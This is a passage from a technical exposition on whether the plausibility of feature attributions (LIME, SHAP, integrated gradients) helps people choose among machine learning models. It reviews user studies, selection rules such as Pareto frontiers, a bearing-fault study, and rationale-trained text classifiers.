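A low plausibility score is therefore a reason to investigate. Retraining without the suspicious feature shows whether it helps. If the error on new data does not rise, little is lost by dropping the feature. If the error does rise, the feature could be a suppressor, a shortcut, part of an interaction or a trace of past decisions, and comparing the feature with the target narrows the possibilities. Judging whether the relation will hold when people use the model also requires knowing how the data arose.

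Whether a model is suitable can depend on its intended use. Caruana (2022) notes that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under the care patients actually receive, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer who instead chose a model with a medically plausible asthma effect would get worse predictions.

The researchers in the pneumonia project had to ask doctors to find the cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, recounts that they raised the rule at their next meeting with the doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but on reflection thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data and suggested fast admission as the reason. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, some of them may be less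 ill when they arrive, and that part of the lower risk would still be valid for triage. How far to redraw the asthma term depends on how much of the effect comes from early arrival rather than intensive care.

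## People choosing between two classifiers from their explanations

Researchers noticed the asthma rule because they could read it in the model. When a model is too complex to read, people have to judge it by its attributions. Several experiments have tested whether people can pick the better of two or three classifiers this way. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the attribution method LIME partly to help people make this choice.

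### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME explains one prediction at a time and needs only the model's outputs. The blog post *LIME*, from April 2016, uses the example of a classifier that judges the review "I hate this movie". The method has four steps:

1. Delete random words to get variants such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie".
2. Run the classifier on each variant and record the probability it gives.
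3. Weight each variant by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these probabilities from the words that remain.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. If $x$ is the original text, $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for variant $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking the words that remain, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

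$$\sum_z \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $D$ is a distance between texts, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME uses the Lasso to choose a few words and then fits their coefficients by least squares. For images, it uses patches of similar pixels instead of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a support vector machine that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting", which comes from the message header, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism group. As with the copyright tag on the horse photographs, the test data have the same pattern, so the test score could not reveal the problem.

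### A simulated choice between random forests

Ribeiro and colleagues first used simulated users to test LIME as an aid to choosing models. They added ten artificial noise features to reviews of books and DVDs. Each noise feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of each class in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests until a pair had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart.

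The simulated user marked as untrustworthy every noise feature that appeared in the explanations of a few validation cases. It then used LIME's linear models to count the validation predictions that would change without the marked features, and chose the forest with fewer such changes. Over 800 runs, it found the better forest more often with LIME than with a greedy method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. LIME did best when the cases were chosen by submodular pick, a procedure that selects cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible.

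Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, repeated the simulation with a variant of LIME that also gives weights to pairs of words. In this variant, "not" and "bad" can each count against a review while the combination counts in its favour. The variant matched the outputs of other classifiers trained on the same reviews more closely than LIME did. Yet it found the better forest about as often as LIME, slightly more often with few explanations and less often with many. One likely reason is that each noise feature is misleading by itself, so information about pairs adds little.

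The simulation assumes much of what a real person choosing between classifiers would have to find out. The simulated user knows in advance which features are untrustworthy and never suspects a useful one. The simulation is also designed so that the untrustworthy features cause the failure. A classifier that uses only those ten features can reach 68% accuracy on the validation data but only 50% on the test data, if the features are independent and all more common in the same class, and the classes are equally large.

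The result therefore shows that LIME can reveal when a model relies on features already known to be bad, but not whether a person would recognise those features as bad. The simulation contained no suppressor variables, and someone who marked one as untrustworthy would reject the better model. It also used only pairs of classifiers that appeared equally good but differed greatly in performance, so it doesn't show how often apparently equal classifiers differ this much.

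### Real people and the newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These participants had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. They chose between the original newsgroup classifier and a version trained without many of the features that don't generalise. To estimate the classifiers' real-world accuracy, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each of the two topics.

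| Classifier | Newsgroup test posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Each participant saw up to six documents, with up to six important words per explanation, and picked the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment compared two explanation methods, LIME and greedy, and two ways of choosing documents, submodular pick and random choice, with 100 people for each combination. Participants were good at identifying the cleaned classifier with all four combinations, and LIME with submodular pick worked best.

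This is impressive because the better classifier, the cleaned one, scored 5.4 points lower on the test posts. But with a gap that large, a selector with a margin of one or two points would never have considered it. The choice was also fairly easy, since "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion.

In a follow-up, participants improved the original classifier themselves by marking words to delete, and the researchers retrained it after each of three rounds. With submodular pick, participants removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of the words. The resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages and took just under 11 minutes of work each. As with the asthma term, people could repair the model instead of choosing among existing ones.

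### Noticing a bad feature without rejecting the model

People don't always act on an implausible attribution. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

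Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found a weaker effect. Their 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for a model that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants said the background-reliant model's attributions did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

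Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, but mostly because they saw its wrong predictions. Wrong predictions are less useful for telling two models apart when both are equally accurate.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The same argument about cats is equally valid, but people more often call the bird argument invalid because they know that birds can fly.

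González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that belief bias can distort experiments like the one with the newsgroup classifiers. If one model clearly contradicts what people believe, they can choose the other without learning much from the explanations. That is a problem for anyone comparing explanation methods, but people choosing a model are meant to use their prior beliefs, and the concern for them is whether those beliefs are enough to choose well.

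González and colleagues used three models that answer questions by marking a piece of text in a Wikipedia passage. All three were based on BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small by today's standards. They measured accuracy by F1, which rewards overlap with the correct text:

- The high-performing model had an F1 of 0.79.
- The medium model, a smaller version of BERT, scored about 20 points lower.
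- The low-performing model had learned to mark the first place where the question's last word appears in the passage. Its F1 was 0.17.

Forty-eight people on Mechanical Turk compared the high-performing model with one of the others on 30 questions each. They saw, side by side, the words that either plain gradients or integrated gradients ranked as most important for each model, and chose the model they thought would perform better. The table shows how often they were right, where guessing would give 0.50.

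| Models compared | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| High and low | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| High and medium | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The difference between the two methods is statistically significant only in the second comparison. González and colleagues explain that the low-performing model's highlights are so odd that people can reject it without much thought, but when both models look more or less sensible, people have to examine the explanations closely. Irrelevant highlights may partly explain the difference in this harder comparison, where about half of the comments on integrated gradients complained of them, compared with about 15% for plain gradients.

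But belief bias can't be the full explanation. It should have made the harder comparison difficult with both methods, but accuracy with plain gradients fell only from 0.89 to 0.85, so the attribution method evidently mattered a great deal. A selector using integrated gradients could have concluded that the two models were equally plausible, although their F1 scores differed by about 20 points. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients were more faithful. If they were, an expert might have made better use of them.

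The results also depend on few people, since each cell of the table has 360 of the 1,440 judgements, or the work of 12 participants. The highlights often revealed the answer, and many comments simply said that one model was right and the other wrong. People could therefore use the explanations to judge the models' predictions, which would not help them choose between two models that give the same answers.

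In a second experiment, 123 participants had to guess which piece of text a model would mark. Without explanations, they guessed the low-performing model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the correct answer 48% of the time. With plain gradients, they guessed the model's answer 69% of the time, compared with 58% for integrated gradients. The order reversed for the high-performing model, whose answer they guessed 79% of the time with plain gradients and 84% with integrated gradients. The method that works best on a good model may therefore not be the best one for recognising a bad model.

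### Classifiers that make the same decisions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, asked 60 participants to choose which of three image classifiers they expected to be most accurate on new images. None of the participants had done research on explainable AI. The classifiers had accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Participants compared them on five images for which all three made the same decision, so only the explanations differed.

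After this first attempt, a third of the participants talked to EMCEE, a chatbot that the researchers had trained to answer questions about explanations. Another third talked to a general chatbot, and the rest spent 15 minutes rereading the material. Everyone then repeated the task. The table gives the share of correct choices, where guessing would give 0.33. The first column averages all three groups.

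| Explanation method | Before | After rereading | After talking to EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM, which shows a smooth heat map of the important regions, was by far the easiest to use. The gains after talking to EMCEE suggest that much of the difficulty was in understanding the explanations, although each figure in the last two columns comes from only five people.

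The researchers picked images on which the more accurate classifiers gave more reasonable explanations, because they wanted to test whether people understood the explanations. They acknowledge that explanations don't always contain information useful for choosing a model. Because the images were picked this way, the experiment can't be evidence that plausibility goes with accuracy, but it does show that people may fail to use that link when it exists. Even on these images, participants with LIME did about as well as guessing at first, and those with integrated gradients did worse.

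The classifiers' overall accuracies were far apart, so people could also have identified the best one with an ordinary test set. The same is true of González and colleagues' models. But in the newsgroup experiment, people used explanations to find a better model that they would have missed if they had relied on the test score.

### The case against plausible explanations

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) should not evaluate or optimise explanation methods by how plausible their explanations are. The paper cites a review of new explanation methods from 2014 to 2020, in which 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

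According to one argument, an explanation method is like a microscope because it is meant to show how the model reaches a decision. Because a model may decide quite differently from a person, a human explanation is the wrong standard for checking whether the method works.

The paper also discusses misleading explanations, which it defines as plausible explanations of wrong predictions. If researchers keep the model fixed and choose the explanation method with the most plausible output, the model makes the same mistakes, but more of them come with a convincing explanation. The paper cites earlier tests on two medical imaging tasks, in which explanations of correct predictions were no more plausible than those of incorrect ones.

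Plausible explanations can therefore limit what a person and a model achieve together. Let the model's accuracy be $A$ and the person's be $H$. If plausibility has nothing to do with correctness, the person accepts right and wrong suggestions with the same probability $q$. Assuming that the person's own accuracy is the same on the cases where they reject the suggestion, the team's accuracy is

$$T = qA + (1-q)H$$

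This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of $A$ and $H$. The paper proves a theorem to this effect. To do better than either alone, people have to accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones. If they accept correct ones with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and their own errors are independent of the model's, then

$$T = aA + H\big[(1-a)A + (1-b)(1-A)\big]$$

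Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. If the person accepts three-quarters of all suggestions, whether or not they are correct, the team is right 77.5% of the time. If the person accepts 90% of the correct suggestions but only 30% of the wrong ones, the team is right 87.4% of the time. Making every explanation more persuasive raises the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong suggestions. If people end up accepting every suggestion, the team is right only as often as the model, 80% of the time.

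The paper's argument about faithfulness is weaker. It infers that plausibility can't be a good indicator of faithfulness from the fact that the two are conditionally independent given the explanation. But two thermometers in the same room can also be independent given the temperature, and you can still use one to estimate the other's reading. A better reason to doubt plausibility as an indicator is that a faithful explanation of a bad model will often be implausible, as when it highlights the copyright tag that the horse classifier relied on.

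### Which objections apply to choosing a model

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* distinguishes between changing the explanation method and changing the model, and objects mainly to the first. It accepts that a model may learn more useful features if developers keep the method fixed and optimise the model for plausibility. Choosing between finished models is similar, except that the person choosing can only use what the models have already learned.

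The microscope argument doesn't count against this use, because one explanation method can show that two classifiers differ, just as one microscope can show that two specimens differ. But the explanations have to be reasonably faithful, which the paper assumes throughout and anyone choosing between classifiers has to establish separately. The choice of method still matters, as the gap between 0.52 and 0.85 in the belief bias experiment shows.

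The objection about misleading explanations applies if people will see the explanations when they use the model. Suppose two models each make 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and users accept 60% of the mistakes from the model with less plausible explanations and 90% from the other. Choosing the model with more plausible explanations then raises accepted mistakes from 120 to 180. Users would probably accept more of its correct predictions too, so the overall effect could be good or bad.

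A selector can check for this by calculating plausibility separately for correct and incorrect predictions on validation data. A model is easier to supervise if its explanations look good when it is right and strange when it is wrong. The paper recommends a similar comparison for evaluating explanation methods. Ease of supervision is a different goal from accuracy under distribution shift, and the two could favour different models.

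Rawal and colleagues' objection to scoring explanations against one fixed answer also applies here, because the list of expected features stays the same from case to case. Someone who scores models against that list favours a model that relies on the same features for everyone. A better model might rely mainly on late payments for some loan applicants and on debt for others. To avoid penalising it, the expert would need to say what should matter for each kind of applicant.

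Selecting for plausibility can also prevent discoveries. If one of two equally accurate models uses a real predictor that experts don't yet know about, its attributions will look less plausible and the person choosing will reject it. Someone who wants to learn from the data as well as make predictions should therefore examine the less plausible model before discarding it.

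## Ranking candidate models on accuracy and plausibility

Someone comparing two classifiers can use judgement, but a written rule is more practical when there are thirty candidates or when a regulator wants to know how a bank chose its model. Such a rule starts from each model's accuracy and plausibility score, and the main difficulty is deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

### Three selection rules

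Let $a(f)$ be a model's accuracy and $p(f)$ its plausibility score, both between 0 and 1. A selector could use any of these rules:

1. One standard error: take the best accuracy, subtract its standard error, and choose the most plausible model that is at least that accurate.
2. Weighted sum: choose the model with the highest $a(f) + \lambda\, p(f)$, where $\lambda$ is the accuracy one would give up for a full unit of plausibility.
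3. Pareto frontier: discard every model that another one dominates, and let a person choose from the rest.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines dominance this way for any number of goals and points out that discarding dominated candidates loses nothing.

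In this invented example, a selector tests three models on the same 3,500 cases:

| Model | Accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.846 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.820 | 0.90 |

The standard error of A's accuracy is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/3500} \approx 0.006$, so the cut-off is 0.844. Only A and B meet it, and B is more plausible, so the one-standard-error rule selects B. With the weighted sum, A and B tie when $0.3\lambda = 0.004$, and B and C tie when $0.2\lambda = 0.026$, so the choice is A for $\lambda$ below 0.013, B between 0.013 and 0.13, and C above 0.13. None of the three dominates another, so a person choosing from the frontier would see all three.

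The one-standard-error rule sets the margin $\epsilon$ of the set of good models according to the precision of the test. Statisticians have long used the same margin to choose the simplest model within it, rather than the most plausible. Under this rule, the choice depends on the size of the test set. If the accuracies stayed the same, the rule would select A with more than about 8,000 cases and C with 140 or fewer. Relying more on experts makes some sense when there is little data, but a standard error doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. A hospital may care about a difference of 0.4 percentage points no matter how many patients it took to detect it.

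When two models are tested on the same cases, the gap between their accuracies should also be compared with the standard error of the difference, not the standard error of one model's accuracy. If exactly one of A and B is right on a share $d$ of the cases, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. For $d = 10\%$ that is 0.0053, larger than the gap of 0.004, so B still passes. For $d = 4\%$ it is 0.0034, smaller than the gap, so B fails and the choice is A.

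The weighted sum requires a value for $\lambda$, whose effect depends on the scale of the plausibility score. For example, squaring the scores keeps their order but changes them to 0.16, 0.49 and 0.81, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the choice moves from B to C. Squaring doesn't affect the one-standard-error rule or the frontier, because they use only the order of the scores. The weighted sum also sets no minimum accuracy, so it could reject the perfect model in the interference example.

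A weighted sum can also miss points on the frontier. An additional model D with accuracy 0.830 and plausibility 0.75 would be on the frontier, because B is less plausible and C is less accurate. But D beats B only when $\lambda$ is above 0.32 and beats C only when $\lambda$ is below 0.067, so no value of $\lambda$ selects it. D is still the right choice for someone who wants the most accurate model with a plausibility of at least 0.72. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) states that, in general, averaging the goals works only where the frontier is convex. The frontier here is not convex, because D lies below the straight line between its neighbours.

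Listing the frontier avoids both problems, but someone still has to choose a model. According to the survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), the list is meant to help users make an informed trade-off. They can consider things that neither number measures, such as the cost of collecting a feature. But they can also choose whichever model gives the most convenient explanation, so it helps to write down the reasons for the choice.

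Some developers prohibit this use of attributions. In *FedEHR-Agents* (2026), AI agents write programs that build predictive models from health records. The agents' instructions require SHAP values for the final model, but only after the program has selected it, and state that the results "must not influence model selection or test-set evaluation". One advantage of this policy is that the attributions remain an independent check on the model. Plausible attributions are weaker evidence that a model is sound if they were the reason for choosing it.

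The highest score among many models also tends to be an overestimate, for purely statistical reasons. If 30 models all have a true plausibility of 0.60 and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.02, the highest measured score will be about 0.64 on average. Accuracy scores are subject to the same bias. A selector should therefore choose a model on validation data, then measure its accuracy and plausibility again on cases not used in the choice.

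### Bearing faults and the frequencies that reveal them

The rules are worth using only if plausibility is related to something that test accuracy misses. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) looks for such a relation in networks that detect damaged bearings from vibration. This is a favourable case for the criterion because the expectation of what a plausible attribution looks like comes from physics rather than an expert's impressions.

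In the bearings they studied, the outer ring stays still while the inner ring and the balls turn. If the outer ring has a crack, each ball strikes it in passing and makes the machine ring briefly. The rate of these impacts follows from the geometry. With $n$ balls of diameter $d$, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter $D$, a contact angle $\alpha$ and $s$ shaft turns per second, it is

$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2}\,s\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

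For example, a bearing with eight balls, $d/D = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0$ has a fault frequency of 80 impacts per second at 1,500 turns a minute and 48 at 900.

Engineers look for this frequency in the envelope of the signal, which traces how strongly the machine vibrates from moment to moment. They split the envelope into its component frequencies, giving the envelope spectrum, and check for peaks at the fault frequency and its multiples. But the networks received raw quarter-second recordings of 16,000 measurements each. An attribution to single measurements looks like a band of coloured noise, in which an engineer can't recognise anything.

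Decker and colleagues therefore rewrote each recording in terms the engineers use. Any signal $x$ can be expressed as an envelope multiplied by a rapid oscillation:

$$x = |x + iH(x)|\,\cos r, \qquad r = \arg\big(x + iH(x)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the Hilbert transform, which shifts every frequency in the signal by a quarter of a cycle. If $z$ is the envelope spectrum and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ the operation that turns a spectrum back into a signal, the network $f$ becomes a function of $z$:

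$$\tilde f(z) = f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)\cos r\big)$$

The oscillation $r$ stays fixed at its value for that recording. In effect, this adds one linear layer in front of the network, which needs no retraining. Standard attribution methods can then assign a number to each frequency of the envelope. As with marginal Shapley values, changing one frequency while holding everything else fixed may create a signal that no machine would produce.

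The plausibility score is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on the fault frequency and its multiples. With $I$ for that set of frequencies,

$$\text{IAS} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Decker and colleagues counted ten multiples and allowed a deviation of 2%, since real machines depart slightly from the formula. These frequencies are a tiny part of the spectrum. In the example with 80 impacts per second they make up less than 1% of it, so many small attributions elsewhere can swamp them. For this reason Decker and colleagues also used a signal-to-noise ratio, which squares the attributions so that large ones count for more:

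$$\text{ISNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i \in I}\phi_i^2}{\sum_{i \notin I}\phi_i^2}$$

A value of 0 means the two parts are equal, and −10 means the part at the fault frequencies is a tenth the size of the rest. Both scores ignore signs, so a network that treated a peak at the fault frequency as evidence of health would score as well as one that used it correctly.

### What the bearing scores predicted

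The data came from Paderborn University and covered healthy bearings, bearings that researchers had damaged on purpose, and bearings that had worn out in accelerated lifetime tests. Decker and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (a network that reads a signal step by step) and a fully connected network to recognise artificial damage in bearings running at 1,500 turns a minute. They then tested the networks on genuine damage, both at that speed and at 900 turns a minute.

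They compared the networks with a simple version of an engineer's method, which reports a fault when enough of the envelope's energy lies at the fault frequencies. Each cell below gives precision (the share of reported faults that are real), then recall (the share of real faults that the model reports).

| Model | Artificial damage (training data) | Genuine damage | Genuine damage, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
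| Convolutional | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.956 | 0.994 / 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.814 | 0.996 / 0.524 |
| Fully connected | 0.980 / 0.996 | 0.958 / 0.639 | 0.487 / 0.462 |
| Engineer's rule | 0.949 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.751 | 0.657 / 0.844 |

Decker and colleagues scored the training faults that the engineer's rule could detect separately from those it couldn't, because an expert has a clear expectation only about the detectable ones. The convolutional network had the highest plausibility on the detectable faults, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. All three networks scored much lower on the other faults, so they evidently used some other sign of damage there. Splitting the cases this way avoids penalising a network for finding faults that experts can't see.

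The plausibility ranking matches the networks' recall on genuine damage, which was 0.956 for the convolutional network, 0.814 for the LSTM and 0.639 for the fully connected network. This supports the criterion, because the plausibility scores came from the training data alone, where the three networks looked almost equally good. But with three networks, a random order would match one time in six. The networks' F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the training data were 0.995, 0.994 and 0.988 respectively, so ranking by training F1 would have given the same order and selected the same network.

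The scores only partly predicted performance at the new speed. Decker and colleagues recalculated them on 200 recordings from the new speed that each network had classified as faulty. All the scores were rather low, but the convolutional network and the LSTM relied on the fault frequencies significantly more than the fully connected network did. Those two also kept a precision above 0.99, while the fully connected network's fell to 0.487, barely above the 0.45 expected from random guessing, since 45% of the recordings have a fault. Recall fell sharply for all three, and the most plausible network missed 42% of the faults.

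Some of the agreement between plausibility and precision was to be expected, because about half of the recordings that the fully connected network classified as faulty came from healthy bearings, which have no outer-ring fault to produce a peak. The score is still useful because a factory can compute it at a new speed before anyone has labelled the recordings. It is better used as a warning about false alarms than as a prediction of how many faults a network will miss.

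Training at one speed may help explain the lost recall. At that speed, a network that responds only to 80 impacts per second would get the same plausibility score as one that recognises impacts at any rate, but only the second would still work when the fault frequency falls to 48 per second. An expert can therefore be right to approve a correct attribution even though the network has learned a rule too narrow for the new conditions. The engineer's rule had about the same F1 score at the new speed as the best network (0.739 against 0.733), though Decker and colleagues had tuned the rule's threshold on each dataset, including the one for the new speed.

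### Training text classifiers along a frontier

The bearing study compared three finished networks. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) also trained the candidates, a series of models that put increasing weight on the words people consider relevant. The expected explanations are rationales, the words in each text that annotators marked as supporting its label, such as "great movie" in a film review.

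The ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, compares the scores that a model gives to different classes for one text. The contrastive rationale loss compares the scores it gives to different pieces of one text for the correct class. Let $\dot X_i$ contain only the marked words of text $i$, and let $\tilde X_{i,1}, \dots, \tilde X_{i,m}$ be $\dot X_i$ together with $m-1$ random selections of words from the same text. If $g(\cdot)_{y_i}$ is the model's raw score for the correct class, the loss is

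$$\dot{\mathcal{L}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{\exp\big(g(\dot X_i)_{y_i}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big(g(\tilde X_{i,j})_{y_i}\big)}$$

Suppose there are two random selections. If the model gives the marked words and both random selections the same score, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If it gives the marked words a score of 2 and each random selection a score of 0, the fraction rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. The model therefore learns to find more evidence in the marked words than in the others.

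Resck and colleagues minimise the weighted sum $w_1\mathcal{L} + w_2\dot{\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy and the weights add up to 1. An algorithm called NISE chooses 30 pairs of weights, each of which gives a model on the frontier, and a person then picks one of the 30 models.

It can do this without missing points like D because the problem is convex. Resck and colleagues kept the language models fixed and trained only a final layer, which amounts to logistic regression on the language models' features. They cite a theorem that every point on the frontier of a convex problem is the solution for some pair of weights. The theorem applies to the two training losses, though, not to accuracy and plausibility on new texts. It also would not apply if they trained the whole network.

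They measured plausibility by ranking the words of each test text with LIME and checking how well the ranking separated marked words from unmarked ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every marked word ranks above every unmarked one.

Resck and colleagues' main example uses HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that annotators labelled and marked. They built a classifier on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to separate hate speech from normal posts. Trained on cross-entropy alone, it classified 84.8% of posts correctly. They also tested it on HatEval, a collection of tweets focused on hatred of specific groups. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with training on cross-entropy alone.

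| Classifier | Accuracy on HateXplain | Plausibility | Accuracy on HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, selected model | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.47 |
| DistilBERT, costlier option | −3.64 | +0.97 | +1.32 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | not reported |
| Logistic regression on word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 | not reported |

The gain on HatEval is the result that bears most directly on whether plausibility improves accuracy under distribution shift, but it is small, and Resck and colleagues report it without a margin of error. They say that accuracy on HatEval generally rose with plausibility, except when cross-entropy had very little weight.

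The option that is less accurate on HateXplain is also less plausible than the selected model, so the selected model dominates it. A selector who kept only the models on the frontier of accuracy and plausibility would therefore have discarded the option that did better on the second dataset. If a sample of the shifted data is available, accuracy on it should be one of the goals used to rank the models.

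The selection rules can lead to different choices here too. If the test set were a tenth of the 13,749 posts, the standard error of the accuracy would be about one point, so the selected model would fall inside the margin and the less accurate option would fall outside it. With a weighted sum, the selected model beats the original only if $\lambda$ is above 0.72, meaning that the selector is willing to give up nearly three-quarters of a point of accuracy for each point of plausibility. For the logistic regression on word counts, the threshold is 1.34.

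Resck and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on three datasets, and in five of the nine combinations the selected model beat the original on both accuracy and plausibility. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the models by hand from plots of the test results. Plausibility scores also stayed very low on the film reviews, where DistilBERT's rose by half a percentage point to about 12%. Ranking the words at random would score about 8%, the share of words that annotators had marked.

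### Keeping the explainer out of the loss

Training does not use LIME. Earlier methods often put an attribution into the loss, for example by penalising gradients on unmarked words. Resck and colleagues avoided this because they did not want to "teach the model how to tweak the explainer". If the loss depends on an attribution, the optimiser can reduce it either by making the model rely on the marked words or by changing the model so that the attribution method highlights those words while the predictions still depend on others. The contrastive rationale loss contains only the model's scores for pieces of text, so an attribution can improve only as a side effect.

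Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to explanations that convince users without being faithful. Resck and colleagues reply that they change how the model decides and never adjust the explanation to please anyone. This is a reasonable defense of the training, but a person still chooses the final model by its LIME scores, and some of the 30 candidates may score high because LIME happens to describe them badly.

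The measured gain in plausibility depended heavily on the explainer. With BERT-Large, a bigger language model, the selected classifier was 0.73 points less accurate on HateXplain than the original. Its plausibility was 2.51 points higher when measured with LIME and 8.79 points higher with SHAP. A selector using a weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.2$ would therefore keep the original under LIME and replace it under SHAP.

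Resck and colleagues also checked faithfulness with two standard tests. Sufficiency measures how well a prediction holds when the model sees only the highest-ranked words, and comprehensiveness measures how much it changes when those words are removed. For DistilBERT on HateXplain, sufficiency improved by 0.25 and comprehensiveness fell by 0.03. The sufficiency gain is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because the contrastive loss trains the model on texts cut down to a few words and would be expected to make it more confident about such texts. The fall in comprehensiveness means that removing the important words affected predictions slightly less than before, which gives no sign that the explanations became more faithful.

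### Searching among accurate models for an expected explanation

Resck and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy. Another approach is to search only among accurate models for the most suitable explanation. In *Diverse Explanations from Data-driven and Domain-driven Perspectives for Machine Learning Models*, Li and Barnard (2024) propose this for the sciences, where a model that contradicts physical law is of little use however well it predicts.

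Li and Barnard's example uses simulated nanoparticles of palladium, gold and platinum. Three kinds of model predicted a property of the particles about equally well but ranked the features differently. Li and Barnard then took a trained neural network, explored a set of similarly accurate models around it, and plotted how much each one relied on each feature. A scientist could use the plot to find a model that relies more on a feature marking "twinned" particles, which are mechanically harder. A follow-up article, *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences* (Li, Wang and Barnard, 2024), proposes sampling a range of good models and then using an optimiser to find those that best match what scientists expect.

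Li, Deng and Barnard (2024), in *EXAGREE*, built such an optimiser. It looks for the good model whose feature ranking $r(f)$ has the highest rank correlation $\rho$ with a target ranking $r^*$:

$$\max_{f \in R(\epsilon)} \rho\big(r(f),\, r^*\big)$$

This has the same form as the one-standard-error rule, except that the user sets the margin and the program searches for candidates instead of taking them from a list. The program starts from one trained model and samples variants that are almost as accurate, each described by a list of numbers called a mask. A small neural network learns to predict a variant's attributions from its mask. The program can then adjust the mask step by step to bring the predicted ranking closer to the target, and it computes the actual attributions at the end. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no good model with the target ranking.

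Rank correlation doesn't reflect where in the ranking a mistake occurs. If an expert expects the order 1, 2, 3, swapping the top two features and swapping the bottom two both give a correlation of 0.5, although most experts would mind the first mistake more. The program therefore returns several candidates so that a person can choose.

The tests of EXAGREE used the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same data in place of an expert's ranking, and no experts took part. On census records, the search left the correlation for a neural network unchanged at 0.85, and on artificial data it raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.82.

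One search started from the logistic regression whose coefficients served as the target. On the census records, the attribution method produced a feature ranking for this model that had a correlation of only 0.82 with the model's own coefficients. The search found a different model with a correlation of 0.93. Since the original model matched the target perfectly by definition, the low score must have come from the attribution method, and the search corrected for that by replacing the model.

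A revised version by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), also called *EXAGREE*, selects models by a single score that combines faithfulness and plausibility. According to its abstract, the method improved both measures on six real datasets and preserved accuracy. In any combined score, a large gain in plausibility could hide a loss in faithfulness, so it helps to look at the two separately.

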